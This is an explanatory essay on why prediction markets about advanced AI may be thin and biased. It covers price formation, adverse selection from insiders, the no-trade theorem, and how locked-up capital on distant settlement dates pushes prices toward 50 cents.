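# Prediction markets on advanced AI: why they may be thin and biased, and how to subsidize them

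## How a prediction market produces a probability, and what it needs from its traders

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts about future events. A contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Its price lies between $0 and $1, and people commonly read it as the probability of the event, so a contract at 30 cents suggests a 30% chance.

The idea behind this reading goes back at least to 1945, when the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices pool knowledge scattered among many people, which no central planner could collect. In 2007, a group of scholars including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman published a statement supporting prediction markets as an aid to public and private decisions. Two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now handle billions of dollars of trades a month, but most of this is gambling. Dan Schwarz, who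 set up Google's current internal prediction market and now runs a company that provides AI forecasts, reported in Asterisk (2026) that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's.

Prediction markets on advanced AI attract little money, even though people disagree about when it will arrive and what harm it might do, and large decisions depend on the answers. Their prices can also differ from what the traders themselves believe. Explaining both problems requires understanding how trading produces a price.

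### One contract, from creation to settlement

Suppose an exchange opens a market on whether a particular AI company will release a new flagship model by 31 December. At the start there are no contracts and no price. Ana offers 60 cents for a YES contract, which pays $1 if the company releases the model in time. Ben offers 40 cents for a NO contract, which pays $1 if it doesn't. Their offers add up to $1, so the exchange takes the dollar and gives Ana one YES contract and Ben one NO contract. Polymarket describes the first trade in its own markets this way, with the same prices. The exchange holds the dollar until settlement, the decision on whether the event happened, and then pays it to whoever holds the winning contract.

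Since a YES and a NO together always pay a dollar, buying NO at 40 cents is economically the same bet as selling YES at 60, as Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, points out. This is why one list of offers can serve both sides. That list is the order book. An example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, a help page, looks like this when one sets the two views of it side by side:

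| Contract | Highest offer to buy (bid) | Lowest offer to sell (ask) |
|---|---|---|
| YES | 71¢, for 75,000 contracts | 74¢, for 5,010 contracts |
| NO | 26¢, for 5,010 contracts | 29¢, for 75,000 contracts |

Both rows describe the same orders. The gap between bid and ask, 3 cents here, is the spread. Traders who want to trade immediately pay it. For example, a trader who bought a YES and sold it a second later would lose 3 cents.

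Suppose Ana's market has reached these prices by November, and she sells her YES at 71 cents to Chloe, who had posted a bid. Ana has gained 11 cents and no longer holds a contract. If the company releases the model, Chloe collects $1, a gain of 29 cents, and Ben loses his 40. If it doesn't, Chloe loses 71 cents and Ben gains 60. In either case, the three traders' gains and losses sum to zero before fees. The volume is two contracts because there have been two trades, but the open interest, the number of contracts still outstanding, is one. CME Group's *Volume and Open Interest Columns Explained* says that futures exchanges count each open contract once, though it has both a buyer and a seller.

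Traders as a group can't make money from each other, so each needs a reason to trade: a belief that he knows better than the person on the other side, a risk to hedge, or a taste for betting. Somebody also has to post the offers that others accept. A market maker is a trader, firm, or program that posts offers both to buy and to sell, for example at 71 and 74, hoping to earn the difference many times over. The danger is that news breaks while the offers are still standing. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the spread between the two prices as compensation for bearing such risks. It also notes that the big platforms now depend on people who quote for profit, whereas early designs often used a formula that always quoted a price. If quoting a contract isn't profitable, its order book may be empty.

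### Whose probability is it?

Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gives a simple example of how beliefs affect prices. A contract trades at 50 cents, and a trader thinks the chance is 60%. She expects to earn an average of 10 cents per contract, so she buys, and enough buying pushes the price up. If all traders held the same belief, the price would settle at that belief. But they would then have little reason to trade, and when traders disagree, it is not obvious which belief the price reflects.

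*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) models a market with many traders, each of whom is too small to move the price, has a fixed budget, and cares only about expected winnings. Such a trader puts the whole budget on whichever side seems underpriced. If YES costs 33 cents, a dollar buys about three YES contracts but only one and a half NO contracts. Each YES contract must be matched with a NO contract, so the market balances only when the NO side has twice as much money. A third of the money then belongs to traders who put the probability above 33%, and two thirds to traders who put it below. In general, the price equals the share of the money whose owners put the probability above the price.

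This shows whether people's beliefs are above or below the price, but not how far. The buyers at 33 cents might think the chance is 34%, or they might be certain the event will happen. If the price is π, the average belief could be as low as π², when the NO side thinks the event is impossible and the YES side's beliefs are just above the price. It could be as high as 2π − π², when the YES side is certain and the NO side's beliefs are just below the price. So at a price of 50 cents, the average belief could be anywhere between 25% and 75%.

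Manski considers prices near zero much more informative because the range there is narrow in percentage points. At 5 cents, it runs from 0.25% to 9.75%. But the top of that range is 39 times the bottom, which is a wide gap for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that the trouble comes from the all-or-nothing betting. People who dislike risk stake only part of their money, and stake more the further the price is from what they believe. The cleanest case is log utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a trader and losing everything is infinitely bad. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

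x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

A negative number of YES contracts means NO contracts. The market balances when traders' purchases sum to zero, which happens exactly when the price π equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Three traders will do as an illustration, if one imagines that each stands for many people of the same kind.

| Trader | Wealth | Belief | Buys at 50¢ | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
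| Engineer | $100 | 90% | 160 YES | $80 |
| Journalist | $100 | 60% | 40 YES | $20 |
| Fund manager | $200 | 25% | 200 NO | $100 |

At 50 cents, traders want two hundred YES contracts and two hundred NO contracts, so that is the price. It is lower than the plain average of the three beliefs, about 58%, because the fund manager has half the money and therefore half the weight. If the fund manager's belief drops from 25% to 5%, the price under log utility falls to 40 cents. Had all three been Manski's bettors, the price would have stayed at 50 cents, because half of the money would still be on each side.

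Real traders presumably fall between these cases or beyond them. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried a range of attitudes to risk and found that when beliefs spread over about ten percentage points, the price is typically within a point of the average. Bolder traders pull prices toward 50 cents, and more cautious ones push them toward the extremes. They also tested their theory on the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush traded at 55 cents, and 62% of the public expected him to win, according to polls. Under every assumption they tried, the average belief consistent with both figures was between 54% and 59%. This was an easy test, because their theory predicts that prices near 50 cents will be accurate. In a harder test, which used 1.4 million probability forecasts from a football contest, market prices also stayed close to the average forecast, and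 where they differed, they were closer to the extremes.

For elections and football, I think Wolfers and Zitzewitz have the better argument, although Manski is right that a price depends on traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that reading a price as a probability is less reliable when the price is close to zero or a dollar, when traders' beliefs are unusually far apart, or when something limits trading. A contract on an AI catastrophe could easily meet all three conditions. Their model also assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet, which is unrealistic for an event that might kill them.

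Whatever we assume about traders' attitudes to risk, the price averages the beliefs of only the people who trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calls the difference between traders and everyone else the selection gap, and finds that it is large in political markets on every trait it could observe. An AI researcher who never bets has no weight in the price, however much she knows. The price also reflects factors other than traders' beliefs, including fees, spreads, stale quotes and the extra return people want for taking risk (*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, 2026).

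### Thin markets and biased markets

People often conflate two complaints about prediction markets, that they are thin and that they are biased. A market is thin if a small order moves the price a lot or can't be filled near the quoted price. It is biased if its price differs systematically from the probability that informed people would give.

An example in Polymarket's documentation illustrates thinness. The best bid for YES is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, so the site displays the midpoint, 37%. A buyer can get 4,200 contracts at 40 cents, for $1,680, before the price rises to 43. When the spread exceeds 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be old if there is little trading.

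Thin markets can be unbiased. Suppose informed people give an event a 40% chance, and the contract on it has a best bid of 30 cents and a best ask of 50. The midpoint, 40 cents, matches their estimate. One enthusiast with $100 might move it to 55, but if enthusiasts push prices too high as often as too low, the errors cancel over many such markets.

Deep markets can be biased. Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention bettors who back the Boston Red Sox for reasons unrelated to the odds. If enough fans do this and too few dispassionate traders take the other side, the price stays too high regardless of how much money is traded. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices of political contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, both large exchanges, are too close to 50%. These markets attract heavy trading; by Asterisk's count, contracts on a US government shutdown alone drew $288 million.

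Thinness and bias need different remedies. Paying someone to post better offers will thicken a thin market, but it will do much less about a bias that comes from something all the traders share, such as a better use for their money over the next ten years. Still, thinness can contribute to bias. A trader who thinks a price is 2 cents too high won't correct it if trading costs 3 cents, so the price won't reflect what she knows. Dubach measured these costs on 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026. For contracts that traded below 10 cents, the distance from the midpoint to the best offer was typically 13% to 18% of the price, compared with about 4% for contracts near the middle of the price range. Correcting the price of an unlikely event therefore costs the most relative to the stake.

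### Three kinds of question about AI

"AI prediction market" covers questions that have little in common apart from the subject.

Markets on near-term product events cover questions such as which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month. They settle within days or weeks, usually against a public list. The answers might matter to an investor or a firm choosing a supplier, but Schwarz doubts that the existing contracts help either, partly because Kalshi's weekly "best AI" markets settle on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

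A market can only pool what its traders know, and they may not know much about distant capability milestones, such as whether an AI system will be able to do all the work of a human researcher before 2035. Schwarz told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that questions about the future of AI are among the hardest there are, and that the best forecasters do not do much better than chance on them. Such forecasts are still in demand. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a European Commission taskforce has discussed how AI companies should estimate when their systems will reach levels of capability that could pose systemic risks, and whether to combine the companies' estimates into one view for the industry. An accurate market price would fit into that process.

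Markets could also cover catastrophes, from a cyberattack that causes billions of dollars in damage to human extinction. Governments and insurers would want these probabilities, and would want them to be accurate at the low end, where the difference between 1% and 5% could decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. A contract on a large but survivable accident could settle like any other, but nobody would be left to collect on a contract that predicted extinction.

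Traders do bet on grim subjects. Schwarz counted 2,821 markets on risks such as a military strike, a measles outbreak or a bank failure on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026. Their total volume was $3.8 billion. The median market had $82,000 and the mean was about $1.3 million, so a few very large markets account for most of the volume. Geopolitics is the biggest category, and 199 of the markets are on armed conflicts and settle daily or weekly.

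These markets benefit from covering a risk that is already in the news. Schwarz argues that a story must be big before it draws enough traders to give a useful price, so the markets can follow a known danger but are poor at discovering a new one. Markets on duller risks do badly even when the stakes are high and settlement is near. In 2021, during the pandemic, Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. They averaged $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December, a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it settled as YES. A single miss like that doesn't prove bias, since 3% events do happen, but Schwarz counts several. No hospital system or health agency seems to have used the prices.

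## Theory: why better-informed traders drive the others away

Anyone who posts an offer on a prediction market loses money to traders who know more than she does. They buy when her price is too low, sell when it is too high, and don't trade when it is right. Economists call this loss adverse selection. A market maker can protect herself only by quoting worse prices to everyone, which drives away the less-informed traders who were covering her losses.

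### What a market maker has to charge

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that this problem alone creates a spread, even if the market maker has no costs, doesn't mind risk, and earns no profit because of competition. A simplified version of their model fits a prediction market well.

Suppose everyone without private knowledge gives an event a 50% chance. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one YES contract. A share m of them know the outcome, so they buy if the event will happen and sell if it won't. The rest are noise traders, who trade for reasons other than information and, in this example, buy or sell at random. The market maker can't tell which traders know the outcome.

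If the event is going to happen, the next trader buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2. If it isn't, only noise traders buy, so the probability is (1 − m)/2. Since the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the chance of the event given a purchase is (1 + m)/2. The contract is then worth that much, so she can't ask less without expecting a loss. By the same reasoning, she can't bid more than (1 − m)/2. The spread is the difference, m.

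When 10% of traders know the outcome, the market maker bids 45 cents and asks 55. She loses 45 cents to each informed buyer, but there are nine noise buyers for every informed one, and they each overpay by 5 cents on average, so she breaks even. When half of traders know the outcome, she bids 25 cents and asks 75, because there is only one noise buyer for every informed one, and he has to overpay by 25 cents on average to cover her loss.

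Few people would keep trading at such prices. Glosten and Milgrom also considered customers who can walk away. In one version, uninformed customers' valuations of the asset are spread evenly between zero and twice its expected value, or $0 to $1 for this contract. The break-even spread is then m/(1 − m), which reaches the full dollar when half the traders know the outcome. At that point, no uninformed person trades.

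| Share who know | Bid and ask if the rest always trade | Trades until the price reaches 95¢, if they do and the event will happen | Bid and ask if the rest can walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45¢ / 55¢ | about 150 | 44¢ / 56¢ |
| 20% | 40¢ / 60¢ | about 40 | 37.5¢ / 62.5¢ |
| 50% | 25¢ / 75¢ | about 6 | no trade |

The third column shows the benefit of informed traders. The market maker learns from each order and adjusts her quotes, and she learns faster when each order is more likely to come from an informed trader. Glosten and Milgrom found that doubling a small share of insiders roughly doubles the spread, but the price comes to reflect their information in a quarter of the time. If the market closes, though, nobody learns from it, and it stays closed until the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way.

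For unlikely events, the ask is further above the public's estimate than the bid is below it. Suppose the public gives a surprise release this week a 5% chance, and half of the traders know whether it will happen. A purchase then raises the estimate a lot, while a sale lowers it only a little, so the break-even bid is 1.7 cents and the ask is 13.6. The midpoint is 7.7 cents, and someone who reads it as a probability will overestimate the chance by half. Thinness therefore produces bias here even though nobody holds a mistaken belief. Glosten and Milgrom noticed the same asymmetry in the shares of a company that might, but probably won't, receive a takeover bid.

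Real market makers don't always fit this theory. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined 738,393 trades in Polymarket's contracts on whether the price of bitcoin would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Over about a day of trading, the accounts that posted offers made $45,300 and retail traders lost $66,700. More than 90% of the regular market makers' profit came from holding the winning side at settlement, where the theory predicts they would lose to insiders. But nobody has inside knowledge of where bitcoin's price will go in the next five minutes, and the professionals posting offers may have been better informed than the traders who accepted them.

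In simulations, *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) found that market makers' profits tended to rise as more traders became informed, because prices then stayed closer to the true value. Market makers did badly when only a small group of traders was informed, since the price could drift a long way and then suddenly reverse. A contract whose outcome is known to a few dozen employees of one company looks more like the second case.

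### Why an offer to bet is itself evidence

The noise traders in this model are essential. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that under certain conditions private information gives people no reason to trade with each other, however much their beliefs come to differ.

They assume that traders don't enjoy risk and have already made every deal worth making before any private news arrives. The traders may disagree about how likely the event is, but they agree about what any piece of news would mean. The traders are also rational, and it is common knowledge that a proposed deal suits everyone, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

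The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after the news arrives, everyone would accept some deal in a situation they could all recognize. Then they could have agreed beforehand to make that deal if the situation came up, and this agreement would have made them better off. But they had already made every deal worth making, so no such deal can exist.

The same paper illustrates the reasoning with a two-person bet. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering an even-money bet on whether a company will release its model on time, with Ana betting that it will. The project is in one of five situations, and Ana and Ben each have partial information about which one.

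| Situation | How likely it is | Chance of release | What Ana knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The true situation is 3. Ana knows it is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of a release at two thirds. Ben knows it is 2 or 3 and puts the chance at one third, so the bet looks good to both of them.

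But Ben would refuse the bet in situation 4. He would know only that it was 4 or 5, and that in situation 5 Ana would refuse because she would know the odds were against her. So if she was willing to bet, it had to be situation 4, where he would probably lose. Since he hasn't refused, Ana can conclude that the situation is 3, where the chance is 50% and she has nothing to gain. Ben can work out the same thing from her willingness to bet. If they dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet. The economist Milton Harris called this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who wouldn't join any club that would have him as a member.

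Hardly anyone reasons like this before placing a bet. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem doesn't explain how prices form, because it assumes every trader can already calculate the right price. That is a fair criticism of the theorem as a description of markets, but the theorem is still useful for identifying what could make people trade, since each possible reason breaks one of its assumptions.

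Noise traders violate the assumption of rationality, at least if one ignores the fun they get from betting. Hedgers violate the assumption that everyone has already made the deals they need. For example, a farmer who fears drought will accept a bet that loses money on average if it pays when his crop fails. A subsidy brings in outside money, so traders as a group can expect to gain.

People who start with different probabilities can bet against each other, but the theorem implies that they will do so once and then stop. To keep trading as news comes in, they must disagree about what the news means. People who follow AI often do. One person takes a record score on a difficult test as a sign that human-level AI is close, while another concludes that the test was poor. Disagreement of this kind could support trading for years.

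### Savers, gamblers and professionals

In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (May 2024), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to explain why there were so few prediction markets. They blamed a lack of demand from the three groups who keep other markets going, rather than the law, which enthusiasts usually blamed. They pointed out that many kinds of contract were already legal in the United States, and that Britain allowed nearly all of them but still had few markets outside sports.

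Savers buy shares and bonds because they expect their money to grow. Prediction markets offer no such growth, so they don't attract savers. Gamblers want excitement and a quick result. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match then in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. The third group is professionals, or sharps, who trade to profit from better analysis. They make their money from savers and gamblers. Without those groups, sharps can trade only with equally skilled opponents, and have little reason to expect a profit.

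Small markets deter professional traders even when the price is clearly wrong. Whitaker and Mazlish imagined a contract that trades at 50 cents but is worth 60, in a market where a $100 order is enough to raise the price to 60. Correcting the price would earn a trader only a few dollars. They thought subsidies could replace the missing savers and gamblers, but doubted that many people would pay for the subsidies. Everyone can read a public price for free, and hiring one good team of forecasters is probably cheaper than paying a crowd.

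My Awesome Newsletter's *Response to “Why prediction markets aren’t popular”* (2024) offered two counterexamples: contracts on the weather and on share-price volatility are also zero-sum, with professionals on both sides, yet people trade them heavily. Trading in contracts on the VIX, an index of expected volatility, took five or six years to pick up, so an empty market may just be new. The response also noted that governments have created markets that private firms hadn't, including a form of crop insurance based on rainfall.

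These examples show that a market can work without gamblers, but not without hedgers. Whitaker and Mazlish had already made an exception for options, currencies and insurance, where one side gives up some expected profit in return for safety. They doubted that many people needed to hedge an event such as the release of a particular AI model. A firm worried about the effects of a release would rather hedge against the changes in share prices that it might cause. The crop insurance is better evidence for subsidies, since a government chose to pay for it and it exists for that reason.

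Whitaker and Mazlish didn't expect prediction markets to expand dramatically, even without legal obstacles. But in January 2026, Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that monthly volume had risen from millions of dollars to billions. The 2024 presidential election alone drew more than $500 million on Kalshi and about $3.7 billion on Polymarket, according to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*.

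They underestimated demand from gamblers. In *Prediction markets need prestige*, Richard Hanania credits their essay with changing his mind about prediction markets, but says the boom disproved its main thesis because exchanges could keep inventing contracts that settle quickly. Alexander mentions one market that took in $686,000 on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in a week.

The rest of their theory has held up well. Gamblers came for sports and other quick bets, as it implies they would, and professionals followed. Fintech Brain Food reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts, in which 0.1% of accounts took 67% of the profits and more than 70% lost money. Elections, which Whitaker and Mazlish had treated as an exception because they have fans, show how this works. In 2024, partisans were the noise traders who gave heavy traders a reason to be there.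 People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. The leanings of casual traders from Democratic and Republican areas differed by about 7 percentage points, but there was no difference among people with more than 100 trades.

Little of the new money has gone to questions that could inform a decision. Schwarz sorted thousands of contracts by whether anyone might use the answer, and reported in Asterisk that the potentially useful ones drew $534 million a month around the 2024 election and about $466 million in early 2026. The median useful market shrank from $81,000 to $42,000. Whitaker and Mazlish therefore seem to have been right about most of the markets that researchers and governments would want, although they were wrong about prediction markets in general.

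### Near events and distant milestones in AI

Employees of a few laboratories know the facts that decide near-term events in AI, such as which models are finished, how well they perform and when the company plans to release them. Nobody knows as much about distant milestones.

The break-even spread depends heavily on how much the informed traders know. Suppose an informed trader doesn't know the outcome, but has learned something that moves the probability from 50% up or down by s. The break-even spread becomes 2ms, where m is the share of traders who are informed. If a fifth of traders have seen a release schedule that settles the question, s is 50 points and the spread is 20 cents. If a fifth have seen an unpublished result that moves the chance of a milestone in 2035 by 5 points, the spread is 2 cents. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) finds the same pattern under more general assumptions,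 with the spread growing in proportion to the share of informed traders, at a rate set by how much each expects to gain per trade.

So adverse selection should hurt markets on near events more. Glosten and Milgrom's insiders can include people who are merely better at interpreting public facts, and distant questions attract few gamblers, so a handful of skilled analysts could make up a large share of the traders. This narrows the gap, but even if half of the traders had the 5-point advantage, the spread would be only 5 cents. If Schwarz is right that the best forecasters barely beat chance on distant questions, their advantage may be even smaller.

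The other complication is that suspicion alone can deter a trader, even if she never trades against an insider. From outside, she can't rule out that some laboratory is further ahead than it admits. A market maker on a ten-year contract also has to worry about any secret that might emerge while her offer stands, although she can withdraw it at any time.

Data on spreads and depth don't yet show how much this matters in practice. If insiders became more dangerous as settlement approached, one might expect market makers to offer less then. Dubach found no such effect on Polymarket after accounting for a market's duration, price and volume. But 82% of the markets in that sample were about cryptocurrency or sports, where the threat from insiders may be quite different from that in a market on a company's release date.

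So if distant AI markets are thin, insiders are probably not the main reason. People disagree openly about these questions, and according to the no-trade theorem, that is a good reason to bet. Distant markets lack gamblers, who won't wait ten years for a result. An analyst with a 5-point advantage may also decide that using it isn't worth tying up money for a decade.

### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

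Scott Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for traders but good for people who want information, and should only make prices more accurate. For example, twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, a large bet on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado raised her price on Polymarket from 4% to 73%, and she won. The bettor may not have been an insider in the usual sense, since he seems to have found a draft of the announcement on the Nobel website. Still, anyone watching the price learned the probable winner early.

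Half a day's notice of a prize is worth little, but a developer's employees could provide several weeks' notice of a powerful AI model, which could be worth a lot to a competitor or a regulator. Astral Codex Ten describes one very successful bettor on Google-related questions as a suspected Google employee. Insiders' knowledge may even be the most useful thing a market can provide about near-term events, because a poll of outsiders can't reveal what none of them know.

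Opponents reply that the people who lose to insiders may stop trading. *WTF Is Going On*, an article about the losers in prediction markets, argues that insider trading discourages the gamblers whose losses fund the rest of the market. In the Glosten–Milgrom model, the market closes when enough of these traders leave, so neither the insider's information nor anyone else's reaches the price.

Much depends on whether the gamblers leave. The same article concedes that many don't. People bet on American sports and then complain online that the games are rigged. A market full of such people can survive a good deal of insider trading, which would probably end a market on an AI safety test with a few dozen careful participants.

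Insiders can also change how a contract settles. Polymarket ran a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, using maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group, to settle it. A few hours before settlement, the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened, and the contract paid out as YES. The institute called the change unapproved and fired a staff member, who Alexander presumes was involved. An employee who runs an AI lab's tests or schedules its releases would have similar opportunities. Alexander's claim about accuracy therefore holds only for insiders who learn the outcome but can't arrange it.

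A rule against insiders would at best reassure the other traders, and it would keep the insiders' information out of the price. Glosten and Milgrom suggested another way to keep a market open. In their model, the market closes because the market maker has to break even on every trade. If she could lose money on some trades and make it back on others, the insiders' information would enter the price, later spreads would be narrower, and everyone could be better off. They had in mind a dealer with some monopoly power, whom the exchange requires to keep the spread within limits. A sponsor could also keep the market open by covering the dealer's losses, and would then be paying the insiders for their information.

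## Theory: how distant settlement and locked-up money distort the price

Suppose an analyst can buy a contract on an AI milestone for 50 cents and thinks it is worth 55, so she expects to make 10%. That is an excellent return if the contract settles next month. If it settles in ten years, the return is less than 1% a year, and she would do better with a savings account unless the exchange pays interest on her stake.

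### The no-trade band

A bet is worth making only if its expected return is higher than what the same money would earn elsewhere. Let q be a trader's probability for the event, T the number of years to settlement, and r her outside return, the annual rate she could earn elsewhere. Assume she cares only about expected winnings and holds the contract until it settles.

A YES contract costs the price p and pays q on average. Invested elsewhere, p would grow to p(1 + r)^T. So she gains by buying YES only if

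p < q / (1 + r)^T

A NO contract costs 1 − p and pays 1 − q on average, so she gains by buying NO only if

p > 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

She does not trade at prices between these two, a range called the no-trade band. If other informed people share her belief and her outside return, nobody gains by correcting a price within the band.

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, its market settles in four years, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, roughly what US Treasury bills have paid recently. At that rate a dollar grows to $1.17 over the four years. Buying YES is therefore worthwhile only if YES costs less than 4.3 cents, and buying NO only if YES costs more than 18.8 cents. If YES trades at 15 cents, three times the true probability, a NO buyer would stake 85 cents to get back 95 on average. That is a return of 2.8% a year, so she buys Treasury bills instead. If she could earn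 10% a year in stocks, she wouldn't buy NO until YES cost more than about 35 cents.

| Probability | Years to settlement | Band at a 4% outside return | Band at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.8¢ to 8.7¢ | 4.5¢ to 13.6¢ |
| 5% | 4 | 4.3¢ to 18.8¢ | 3.4¢ to 35.1¢ |
| 5% | 10 | 3.4¢ to 35.8¢ | 1.9¢ to 63.4¢ |
| 50% | 1 | 48.1¢ to 51.9¢ | 45.5¢ to 54.5¢ |
| 50% | 4 | 42.7¢ to 57.3¢ | 34.2¢ to 65.8¢ |
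| 50% | 10 | 33.8¢ to 66.2¢ | 19.3¢ to 80.7¢ |

For a given horizon and outside return, the band has the same width at every probability, but its position relative to the true probability changes. In the four-year case at 4%, the band is 14.5 cents wide. For a 50% event it extends 7.3 cents in each direction, so the price may be imprecise without being biased. For a 5% event it extends less than a cent below the true probability and almost 14 cents above it, and for a 95% event the reverse is true. Traders therefore correct prices that are too extreme but leave in place those that are too close to 50%.

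This happens because betting against an unlikely event ties up most of a dollar to win a few cents, while betting on it ties up only a few cents.

*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), a blog post, says locked-up money explains a price of about 30% on a Manifold contract that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. With a little over six years to go, a return of 5% a year elsewhere would have been enough to deter a trader who put the chance at 5% from correcting the price, even if they were sure of collecting their winnings. Because Manifold uses play money, that return would have to come from other markets where the same play money could be bet.

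### How far apart two traders have to be

Open disagreement about AI gives people a reason to bet, but because betting locks up their money, they must disagree by more than a minimum amount for the bet to be worthwhile. Suppose Ana buys YES and Ben buys NO, paying a dollar in total. Ana expects to receive her probability for the event, and Ben expects one minus his. Both expect to beat their outside returns only if these two amounts add up to more than (1 + r)^T, so Ana's probability must exceed Ben's by more than (1 + r)^T − 1.

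With four years to settlement and a 4% outside return, two traders' probability estimates must be at least 17 percentage points apart for both to expect more from betting against each other than from investing elsewhere. At a 10% return, the gap must be 46 points. Once the horizon is long enough for outside investments to double, about 18 years at 4% or 7 years at 10%, even a person certain that the event will happen and a person certain that it won't could not both expect to do better by betting than by keeping their money in the bank or in shares.

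### Where the price ends up

The band shows which errors nobody will correct, but not where the price will settle when traders disagree. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) models this by adding time discounting to Manski's market, in which each trader stakes a whole budget on whichever side seems underpriced. A dollar at settlement is worth only 1/b today, where b is greater than 1. A trader buys YES if q is above pb, buys NO if q is below 1 − (1 − p)b, and otherwise stays out.

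The conditions are the same as before, with b in place of (1 + r)^T, but here the price is fixed and beliefs vary. If the price is 20 cents and b is 1.17, everyone whose belief is between about 6% and 23% stays out of the market. As b rises, this range widens and trade dwindles.

At a price of 20 cents, the range extends further below 20% than above it, so it removes more NO buyers. But a dollar buys five YES contracts and only one and a quarter NO contracts, so each YES buyer who leaves takes away more demand. For small values of b − 1, these two effects cancel. The price still rises if more people hold beliefs just below it than just above it, because the NO side then loses more demand. When the price is under 50 cents, any symmetric spread of beliefs with a single peak meets this condition, because the price in Manski's market already lies between the typical belief and 50%. Page and Clemen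 also simulated markets of 10,000 traders with b at 1.1 and 1.2. The price moved toward 50 cents whether or not traders disliked risk, and the distortion was greatest for very likely and very unlikely events.

Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, started from the premise that traders enter a market only if they expect to gain more than they would by investing elsewhere. YES and NO buyers also need different amounts of capital, which Maresca illustrates with a contract worth about 20 cents. If it is underpriced by 2 cents, a YES buyer can earn about 11% on the stake, but if it is overpriced by 2 cents, a NO buyer can earn only about 2.5%. Over two years, only the YES buyer's return looks attractive, so YES buying pushes the price above traders' average belief until demand is equal on both sides.

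Maresca extended this model to include traders with different attitudes to risk and the option of investing in shares. The extended model predicts that a contract on an event two years away with a 5% chance of happening will trade at about 11 cents, although the traders in Maresca's simulation made a much smaller error.

The unequal stakes bias the price directly in Antweiler's model, whereas in Page and Clemen's the bias depends on who drops out, and therefore on how traders' beliefs are distributed. To account for waiting, Antweiler counts the return on other investments, while Page and Clemen allow for any preference for money now, which can be much stronger. A gambler who puts $100 into a one-year contract can't gamble with it for a year. A skilled trader who makes 2% on each short trade gives up more than 10% by missing five of them. Interest at a bank's rate would compensate a saver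 for waiting, but not the gambler or the trader.

Page and Clemen's model also rules out extreme prices. Even someone who is certain of winning won't pay more than 1/b for a contract. If b is 1.17, the limit is 85 cents. The same limit applies to NO contracts, so nobody should trade YES below about 15 cents. Yet people trade long-dated contracts at prices outside this range. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders may enjoy gambling or want to influence the price. Contracts on rare disasters ought to have low prices, so if Page and Clemen are right, those prices depend on the traders who care least about accuracy.

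### Betting against the Second Coming

In 2025 Polymarket listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. The price reached 5 cents in the first few days and then steadied at 3 cents (Eric Neyman, *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, 2025). A trader could have won more than $13,000 by betting against it, but only by locking up over $1 million until the end of the year, for a return of about 1%.

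The theory fits the price well. With nine months left and a return of 4% a year available elsewhere, someone certain that an event won't happen should buy NO only if YES costs more than 2.9 cents. According to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), people put about $3.3 million into the market over the year, mostly on NO. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a post on an economics blog, describes the same pattern in elections, where candidates with no chance can trade at 4 or 5 cents early in a race because betting against them pays no more than a bond.

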